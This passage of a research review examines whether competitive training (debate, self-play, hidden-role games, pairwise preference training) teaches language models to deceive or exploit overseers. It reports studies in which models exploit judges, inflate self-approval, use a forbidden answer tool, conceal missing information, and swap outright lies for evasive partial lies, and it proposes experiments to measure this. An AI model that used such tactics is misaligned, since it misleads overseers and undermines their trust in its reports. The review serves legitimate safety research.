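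Other debate experiments also give mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, describes separate work in which training against a weaker judge made mathematical answers more accurate but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. The paper's own finding, stated in its title, suggests that AI judges may be a poor guide to how well human overseers would cope. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in a more elaborate form of debate, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which didn't train the debaters, found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

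### Rivals that never meet

Debaters can see and answer each other's arguments, but models can compete without doing so. In many forms of preference training, an evaluator picks the better of two answers and the developers train the model to write more like the preferred answer. This is competitive training in a literal sense, but because the two answers can't affect each other, the evaluator's beliefs are still the only ones worth exploiting.

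A small calculation shows how this favors whatever the evaluator likes. Suppose a share p of a model's sales pitches are exaggerated, and buyers choose an exaggerated pitch over a plain one with probability w. If the developers keep only the winner of each pair, the exaggerated share becomes

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

The first term covers pairs where both pitches exaggerate, and the second covers pairs where only one does. If p is 10% and w is 70%, one round raises the share of exaggerated pitches to 13.6%, and a second raises it to about 18%. This happens even if the model has no information about its rival. Scoring each pitch separately would push the model in the same direction.

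Comparing answers in pairs can make exploitation worse. In a preliminary test, Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once and rewarded only the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Side-by-side presentation had helped the judge in double consultancy, but there the two consultants always defended opposite answers. Two samples from one model may share a mistake, and training gives the model no incentive to point it out.

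The best-known evidence that competition makes models less honest comes from a contest of this kind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, so the competitors were always samples from the same model. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who gave their thoughts and chose between the messages. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning that preceded it, and discarded the other message.

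The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had been told to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked about a thousand new messages per task for harmful content by comparing each message with its source. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with relative changes in brackets. The last column shows results for models that were also trained to predict what the audience was thinking.

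| Behavior and model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained to predict thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populism in campaigns, Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
| Populism in campaigns, Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
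| Disinformation in campaigns, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| Disinformation in campaigns, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior in posts, Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| Disinformation in posts, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |

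Harm increased in nine of the ten rows, but the largest percentage increases come from low starting points. The 189% increase is a rise of about three percentage points. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation is roughly five more pitches out of 1,024, and its win rate in sales hardly changed. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Some of the flagged changes were minor. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. In a clearer case, a pitch for a watch cover invented a silicone material.

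The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than the results do. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

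To test whether the gains carried over to people, the researchers asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's description over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated buyers had preferred it at nearly the same rate.

Lies can explain only a small part of this advantage, so most of it must have come from other changes in the writing. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresenting the product. Even if all of those pitches had won their comparisons, they would account for at most 1.3 points of the 6.2-point lead over an even split. The experiment shows that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people, but not that the model did so through deception.

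*Moloch's Bargain* shows that rewarding a model for beating a rival can increase harmful content, but it is less clear than its framing suggests about whether competition adds risk beyond that of approval training. The rival was another sample from the same model and never got to reply, and the reward came from an audience's approval, so the results could equally support the view that approval training already causes this harm. El and Zou didn't train a model on audience ratings of single messages, which would have shown whether the contest itself made any difference.

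The second training method is relevant to evaluator modeling because it added a prediction task to the training on preferred messages. Given both messages, the model had to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought of them. Across the ten rows of the table, harm rose by an average of 0.95 percentage points with the first method and 1.02 with the second. Explicit practice at predicting the audience therefore added little harm on average, although it made Qwen's posts less accurate and Llama's more accurate.

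The comparison shows that harm can rise without direct training on the audience's thoughts. It doesn't show that evaluator modeling is harmless, or whether the model was representing the audience when it did harm. El and Zou trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about finished messages, and it may not have used that knowledge when it wrote new ones. The first method could also have taught some evaluator modeling, because the model may already have considered the audience in the reasoning that the method reinforced.

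### Self-play without an opponent

Some researchers use "self-play" to describe training a model on its own judgments, even when it has no opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models answered grade-school math problems and then judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training favored the answers they accepted over the ones they rejected, but nothing rewarded them for catching mistakes.

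After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared, so the judge caused it, not the training algorithm.

The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other judges, including some from other model families:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
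|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

This supports the view that competition adds little, because the model never faced an opponent and still became better at producing errors that many evaluators accept. It also complicates Arnesen and colleagues' finding that consultants' persuasiveness carried over poorly to a new judge. Whether approval training teaches a model to persuade in general or to exploit one judge's quirks may depend on how many weaknesses the judges share.

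Zhou produced the large effect by having the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so it was usually wrong and had little chance of improving. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 80% here. When the model could reason first and got most answers right, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, inflation appeared in three of five runs. As in the flawed reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues criticized, models are most likely to learn to convince when they can't learn to be correct.

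Zhou removed most of the problem by making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. The judge could already solve these problems, but seeing a plausible answer first caused it to make mistakes. This remedy requires a judge that can do the task itself, which future overseers may not be able to do.

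### An opponent that works for the overseer

An evaluator can also use an opponent to find what she missed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained an agent alongside a monitor that looks for deception. The ordinary reward depends only on the visible outcome, but the monitor reads everything the agent did. If it makes an accusation, it must cite evidence, and a fixed model called the verifier checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The monitor earns reward for accusations that the verifier confirms and loses reward for false ones. The agent receives

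visible reward − λ × confirmed deception,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose cheating raises the agent's visible reward by 0.5, the monitor catches it with probability q, and a confirmed case carries a penalty of 1.5. Cheating then gives the agent a net gain on average only if q is below one third. The theory behind the method requires a verifier accurate enough that the monitor gets more reward for honest accusations than for false ones. The researchers also update the monitor faster than the agent, so that the agent can't easily adapt faster than the monitor does.

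In one of their tasks, models had to answer questions by web search but also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. The table shows how often each model used that tool and, in brackets, how often it succeeded without the tool.

| Model | Before training | Reward for outcomes only | Monitor that doesn't learn | Monitor that learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% (15.8%) | 99.7% (0.0%) | 48.0% (21.3%) | 0.0% (38.2%) |
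| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% (27.6%) | 99.9% (0.0%) | 97.3% (0.0%) | 0.0% (46.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% (33.2%) | 100.0% (0.0%) | 24.8% (37.6%) | 0.0% (47.4%) |

Even without an opponent, ordinary reinforcement learning took misuse of the tool from rare to nearly certain. Most of this misuse was open rule-breaking. The models passed off the tool's output as normal search results in only 5 to 15% of cases, so the near-100% misuse rates overstate how much training taught them to deceive.

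Outcome training didn't always increase deception, either. In another task, the agent played a professional with a hidden mistake or motive, and a user asked about it. After training on a reward model's scores, Gemma was deceptive in 93% of cases, slightly more than before, but Qwen3-8B's deception rate fell from 69% to 31%. When training included a monitor that learned, all three models' rates fell below 10%.

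Li and colleagues found that agents facing a fixed monitor could become less deceptive at first, then more deceptive once they found a deception the monitor missed and training reinforced it. A monitor that adapted removed the advantage of deceiving, although training against an adaptive opponent might be expected to produce ever better deceptions. The monitor could see the whole record, which the poker players and voters in earlier experiments couldn't. Even a monitor weaker than the agent worked about as well.

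This is the clearest case in which adding an opponent reduced misconduct, but the competition was a special kind. The opponent wins by telling the truth about the agent, and the agent gains nothing by fooling the opponent once the verifier has good evidence. The results come from small models in tasks where the monitor was present during training, so they don't show how the agents would behave in unfamiliar situations without a monitor.

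### Games that replace the judge

If learning to please evaluators is the problem, developers might remove the evaluator by turning a task into a game with a definite winner. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, did this for writing and summarization, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Their game, SpyRL, has five players. Four read a full document, while the fifth, the spy, reads a version with part of the text hidden. All five write a summary, read each other's summaries, and vote on who the spy is.

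The program knows who the spy is, so it can reward each voter for being right without asking anyone's opinion. The writers' rewards are less objective because they depend on the votes. If S is the number of votes against the spy and A is the average number against the other four writers, then

spy's reward = −β(S − A),

where β sets the strength of the contest. The other four share the opposite amount, with an adjustment that penalizes whichever of them attracts more suspicion than the rest. The writers' rewards always sum to zero.

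Suppose β is 1. If three players suspect the spy and two suspect the same informed writer, A is 0.5 and the spy earns −2.5. If nobody suspects the spy, the five votes go to the others, A is 1.25, and the spy earns +1.25. The spy therefore gains 3.75 points by making the others believe that it read the whole document. The game rewards belief exploitation by design, and Wang and colleagues write that training encourages outputs that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive".

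The informed writers have a better incentive because they can avoid suspicion by writing a complete and accurate summary. In test games, the players who attracted more votes did tend to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower. But these writers still depend on evaluators' opinions. SpyRL replaces an outside judge with peers who have a reason to vote accurately, which should make them harder to flatter.

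SpyRL improved the model's writing. In blind comparisons, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 80% of the time for one set of prompts. When GPT-4o compared the SpyRL model with a model trained on GPT-4o's own ratings, the SpyRL model won just under half the time. A developer could therefore rely much less on an outside judge without an obvious loss of quality.

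Those scores don't show what the model learned from playing the spy. One fifth of its writing practice rewarded it for hiding that it was missing information. An overseer would especially not want that habit in a summary of a long report. The model may have learned to infer the missing parts sensibly, to avoid mentioning them, or to invent them. Researchers could find out which by giving the trained model an incomplete document outside the game and seeing whether it admits the gap.

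Other games are scored without any judgment of quality. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, in which a hidden side plays against the majority. The game program declares the winner, and both stages of training use that result. A model can't earn reward by flattering a rater or sounding confident to a reward model, but whenever it plays on the hidden side, it has to keep the other players from finding out who it is.

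Replacing human approval with such games could therefore lower the risk that a model learns to please its evaluators, while giving it more practice at concealment. If a developer instead added the games to ordinary feedback training, the model would get that practice and still be rewarded for pleasing its evaluators.

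## Does the added skill reach human overseers, and how could the addition be measured?

Competitive training can make a model better at manipulating its overseers only if ordinary training has not already developed that skill fully. The added skill must also work on people, although a model's opponents in training are usually other models.

### How well do trained models predict people?

If approval training taught a model most of what it could learn about people, the model should predict human behavior better with that training than without it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an "aligned" version from the same developer, typically also trained on human preferences.

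The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other player accepts or rejects each proposal. The researchers gave a model the rules and the conversation so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. The model whose probabilities correlated better with the real decisions won the comparison. Each pair of models had up to four comparisons, one for each family of games, and the researchers dropped comparisons with unreliable predictions.

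They also tried two simpler kinds of decision: games that people play only once, and choices between two lotteries.

| What the models predicted | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the result in the first row. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, the base models still won five times as often. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones either.

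In one of the multi-round games, the buyer is in much the same position as an overseer who reads a model's reports on its own work week after week. In each of 20 rounds, a seller learns whether a product is good and sends a message to the buyer, who decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to decide how far to trust someone with a reason to exaggerate. The buyers were people, and the interface didn't show that the seller was a language model. Base models predicted the buyers better in 32 of 36 comparisons.

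Shapira and colleagues think that alignment shifts a model's predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends. In one-shot games, people play roughly as game theory predicts, and the aligned models' predictions were also closer to the theory. But over several rounds, people bluff, return favors and punish bad treatment. Within the bargaining games, aligned models won 61 comparisons and lost 32 in the first round, but won only 4 and lost 82 from the second round on.

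This is evidence against the idea that approval training builds a good general model of people, so competitive training may still add a lot of skill. But none of the 10,050 decisions was a rating of a model's answer. A model that is poor at guessing when a buyer will stop trusting a seller could still be very good at guessing which of two answers a rater will prefer. Skill at predicting raters may be all it needs to get faulty work past an overseer who reads one report and never comes back to it.

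The test also recorded each model's immediate prediction, with no chance to reason first. Shapira and colleagues argue that aligned models still have the knowledge, since they did better on some tasks, and that training changed only which patterns of behavior they express. If so, a reward for beating people over many rounds might bring the skill back quickly. The aligned models had received different mixtures of training, so the results don't isolate the effect of human feedback. The researchers could test only open models, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. Among the models tested, the gap tended to grow with model size.

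*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also reports that models match human behavior less well after post-training, across model families and sizes, and that the effect is larger in newer models. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on what people wrote as a remedy. This made the models' responses harder to tell from human ones, while training on preferences had smaller or less consistent effects.

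So a model can learn more about people, but it may have to learn this from people. If post-training has made the model behave less like a person, then self-play teaches it to predict a copy that is a poor substitute for an overseer.

### What carries over from games

Most of the benchmarks on which self-play helped Liu and colleagues' models tested mathematics and science. The models were small by current standards, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 42.4% to 61.6% on AMC-23, a set of contest problems, and from 30.6% to 40.1% on graduate-level science questions. These gains may be hard to reproduce. When Feng and colleagues reran the method with the official code, the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, below the 50% they measured for the untrained one.

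Liu and colleagues also tested their models on games left out of training. In one game, Truth and Deception, a player who knows which of several statements is true tries to mislead the other player, who asks questions and then must pick the true one. The opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Games of Truth and Deception won |
|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 75.5% |
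| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Self-play on Kuhn Poker | 81.6% |
| Self-play on negotiation | 82.8% |
| Self-play on all three | 84.0% |

Self-play probably improved the base model mainly by teaching it to play any text game competently, rather than to deceive. Tic-tac-toe, in which nothing is hidden, produced most of the improvement, and the games with hidden information added only two to four points more. The win rate also mixes skill at misleading with skill at finding the truth. Liu and colleagues didn't test their models on human opponents, or on anyone supervising the models' work.

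A model might deceive people better if training on games taught it theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. Researchers usually test for this with short stories. For example, Jack sees beans in a green crate and leaves the room. Emma then moves the beans to a red envelope, and the model has to say where Jack thinks they are.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such questions and rewarded it for correct answers. They trained one version on each of seven combinations of three question sets. On one set, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on a fourth set, which they kept out of training, the seven versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Changing the question format removed most of the benefit. When the models had to list everyone who knew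 a fact, instead of answering yes or no about one person, the best of them scored 45.9%, compared with 43.0% before training.

Another result suggests that the model had learned something other than how to track beliefs. After training on questions with up to three layers of belief (what A thinks B thinks C thinks), it got 73% of the one-layer questions right and 94% of the four-layer ones, which it had never seen, even though more layers should make a question harder.

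*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation. In that set of questions, the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene. Applying this rule gets 99% of the three- and four-layer questions right without any reasoning about beliefs. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight sets they checked, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on.

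They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on a set without shortcuts and tested it on two others. Its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on one and from 62.0% to 71.0% on the other. This counts against a general claim that small models can't learn to track beliefs. But the larger gain was on a set that Zhong and colleagues had identified as having shortcuts, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

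Neither study used opponents, so neither shows what models learn about other minds from playing games. But both show that a model can easily earn rewards on questions about beliefs without learning to track those beliefs, and a game with a predictable opponent could also have shortcuts.

### Better liars, or different ones?

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence on deception. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary post-training. They first trained it to imitate the winning turns of stronger models in three hidden-role games, then used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B.

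When the model played on the hidden side, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Gemma from 52% to 74%, but left it at 37.5% against a model it hadn't met in training. When it played for the majority, which has to find the hidden players, it improved by about 16 points against both opponents. So only the model's gains in catching deceivers carried over to the new opponent.

That is reassuring, because overseers would also be new to the model. But the model had trained against only one opponent, and the researchers suggest that training against a wider variety might teach it forms of deception that also work on new opponents.

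In a further test outside the games, the model held 290 conversations as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. In one, it had to discuss a product with a faulty zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the person it was talking to and also judged its answers. A "partial lie" is an answer that conceals or equivocates without stating anything false.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
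|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Here, outright falsehoods halved and partial lies doubled, while reinforcement learning left the share of truthful answers roughly where imitation had put it. Milkowski and Weninger's results had raised the opposite possibility, that opponents would bring back the outright lies that human feedback discourages. The model's play had changed in a similar way. When it played on the hidden side, it told fewer lies that the other players could check and more often accused someone it knew to be innocent, an accusation the record of the game couldn't disprove.

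This suggests that competition can change how a model treats people outside the game. *Four Bridges* (2026), which describes another deception game, gives some reason to expect that. Two methods for making models more honest, which researchers had developed on tests where models report on themselves, also worked in this game. Deception in games and deception elsewhere may therefore share some causes. But the evidence comes from making models more honest, and training might not spread dishonesty as easily.

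It is harder to tell whether an overseer would be better or worse off with the trained model. A customer who asks about the zipper and gets a flat denial will probably believe it. An evasive answer might make the customer suspicious, or it might mislead them just as well and be harder to complain about later. Counting each kind of lie can't show which model is worse for the overseer, because the harm depends on what the listener ends up believing.

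### Measuring what the listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment. They list the facts that matter to the listener and estimate the probability that the listener gives to each one. The gaps between these probabilities and the truth add up to a distance, and

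belief misalignment = (distance after the conversation − distance before) / number of the speaker's messages.

Suppose a house has no garage and its roof is new. The buyer initially gives each feature a 50% chance, so the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller sends two messages that don't mention the roof but hint at plenty of room for a car, and the buyer becomes 80% sure that there is a garage. The distance is now 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the misalignment is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The measure therefore detects the deception even though the seller hasn't said anything false.

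To check the belief misalignment measure, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations between language models. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

They also compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 when the prompt said nothing about deception. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more misleading conversations.

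| Speaker's task | 8B model, base → tuned | 70B model, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Get a buyer to view a house | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Give advice on nutrition | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Ask for a donation to charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargain over a set of items | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

The tuned models misled their listeners more than the base models did only when they were selling a house. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the base models may have scored low on that task because they couldn't pursue a sale well enough to gain from deceit. They also write that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining, but these figures don't show that. Ordinary post-training seems to have made these models more misleading in one task and less misleading in others, so the baseline for marginal risk depends on the task.

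Developers can also use belief misalignment as a penalty in training. A Llama model trained this way scored 0.11 on the measure in the house task, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned model. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though the researchers don't consider the loss significant. A developer who trains on the measure would need another test to tell whether the model had become honest or had only learned to satisfy the measure.

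For research on overseers, the formula has two weaknesses. It adds up all the facts, so a seller can offset a lie about the garage by telling the truth about the roof. It also counts only changes in belief. Suppose an overseer already thinks a program works, and the model's report leaves out a bug. Reading the report doesn't change her belief, so the misalignment is zero, even though the model has benefited from her mistake.

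Researchers could fix the second problem by comparing her beliefs with what she would have believed after an honest report. If an honest report would have left her 0.1 from the truth and the model's report leaves her 0.8 from it, the model's report has left her 0.7 further from the truth than an honest one would have, whatever she believed at the start. This follows Sobel's definition of deception, which compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. Researchers could measure the difference by giving the two reports to different groups of people and asking each group how confident they are in the relevant facts.

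### Four versions of one model

To find out how much competition adds, researchers could train four versions of one model, one with human feedback, one with competition, one with both and one with neither. Each version would then report on its work to people who had played no part in the training. The researchers would know the truth about the work, and would count how often these overseers formed a false belief that favored the model.

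Suppose the results were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4% | 7% |
| Feedback | 14% | 16% |

Even the model with neither kind of training misleads people 4% of the time, because unclear or mistaken reports also create false beliefs. The marginal risk is the difference within the bottom row, 2 percentage points. Feedback alone adds 10 points and competition alone adds 3, so if the effects added up, the model with both would mislead people 17% of the time. The actual figure is slightly lower, at 16%, as we would expect if the two kinds of training taught partly the same thing.

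Suppose instead that the first three results are the same but the model with both kinds of training misleads people 25% of the time. Competition then adds 11 points to the rate from feedback alone. The effects compound, since feedback multiplies the original 4% rate by 3.5 and competition multiplies it by 1.75, which together would give 24.5%. This could happen if feedback taught the model to pay attention to its judge, and competition taught it to use what the judge doesn't know. A researcher who trained only the first three versions couldn't tell this case from the previous one.

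Liu and colleagues did something similar for reasoning ability, with training on checked mathematics answers in place of human feedback. The base model averaged 34.0% on eight benchmarks. Training on checked answers alone raised this to 46.0%, self-play alone to 44.5%, and checked answers followed by self-play to 48.1%. Self-play therefore added 10.5 points by itself but only 2.1 points after training on checked answers. With self-play first, the final score was 46.5%, so the order may matter. These results don't show how the effects on deception would combine, but they do show that the design is practical for small models.

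The same comparison would be harder to make with overseers. If the true rates were 14% and 16%, researchers would need about 5,000 test conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 14% and 25%, about 200 with each would be enough.

Results also vary from one training run to the next, so a small added risk could easily go unnoticed. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* reports that when ten models were trained with the same recipe, their win rates on unfamiliar games had a standard deviation of 2 to 3.3 points. If the rate of misleading overseers had a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would have to train each version 18 times before a difference of 2 points was twice its standard error.

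All four versions need the same amount of training computation, since extra training of any kind can change a model. Researchers could train the versions without competition to predict the next word in transcripts of the same games, with no reward for winning. This would give every version the same exposure to bluffing. But imitation isn't neutral either, since imitating the winning turns in the social games had already made that model lie less often. Researchers might therefore try more than one substitute for competitive training.

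Versions trained without feedback may mislead few people only because they can't follow instructions well enough to write a convincing report. The researchers should therefore first train all four versions briefly to imitate the same example answers. They should also record the quality of each version's work, so that they don't mistake incompetence for honesty.

The test also needs a task in which misconduct can still increase. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, training on outcomes alone had already raised misconduct to nearly 100%, so adding an opponent could hardly have raised it further. A task in which the feedback-only model misbehaves about a third of the time would be more informative.

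Finally, the overseers in the test should be people who see only part of the work. Consultants in the debate experiments had partly learned the quirks of one judge, so a test with the judge used in training could exaggerate the danger. It could also miss a danger if competition had taught the model tactics that work on people but not on that judge.

### Separating prediction from exploitation

If overseers were misled more often after competitive training, that alone wouldn't show what the model had learned, and two possibilities would need separate tests. The model might have become better at predicting overseers' verdicts, which would help it find reports they accept. Or it might predict verdicts no better than before but be more likely to use what overseers can't see.

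To test verdict prediction, researchers could show the model finished pieces of work, describe an overseer and ask whether she would accept each piece. They would score the model only on how well its predictions matched her real decisions, so it would gain nothing from her approval. Some overseers should have unusual standards, because otherwise a model could do well just by knowing what most raters like. Shapira and colleagues' method would work here, and their data on human buyers could provide a first test of whether competition improves predictions of trust.

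To measure belief exploitation, researchers could give the model a task with a known flaw and vary only whether the overseer can see the flaw. The model would know which situation it was in. Suppose the version trained only on human feedback mentions the flaw 90% of the time when the overseer can see it and 80% when she can't, while the version that also had competitive training mentions it 90% and 60% of the time. The drop has grown from 10 points to 30. If both versions predict her verdicts equally well, competitive training has made the model more willing to exploit her ignorance without improving its knowledge of her preferences.

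A model that predicts verdicts better but still reports every flaw would be less worrying, since it might only be explaining its work more clearly. The grader gap can't distinguish this case from the worrying one, because it shows only whose preferences a model follows.

Researchers could also instruct both versions to mislead the overseer, to test whether competition had changed the model's abilities. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this in their bargaining task. The tuned Llama models misled more effectively than the base models when instructed to, even though tuning hadn't made them more misleading by default. Part of the difference may be that tuned models are better at following any instruction. Still, the result shows that a model's ordinary behavior is a poor measure of how well it could deceive someone if it had a reason to.

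### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained all four versions and tested them on overseers. The social games experiment comes closest. It started with a model that had already been through ordinary post-training, added competition, and measured honesty outside the games. That covers the bottom row of the table, but a language model took the person's place in the conversations. Kenton and colleagues also compared training with and without an opponent, but they didn't test whether people ended up with false beliefs.

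Researchers could improve on the social games experiment without training a new model by having people talk to the model from before and after its game training, then asking them what they believed. This would show whether people see through the partial lies that became more common. To find out whether the effects of human feedback and competition compound, researchers would still have to train the two versions without human feedback.
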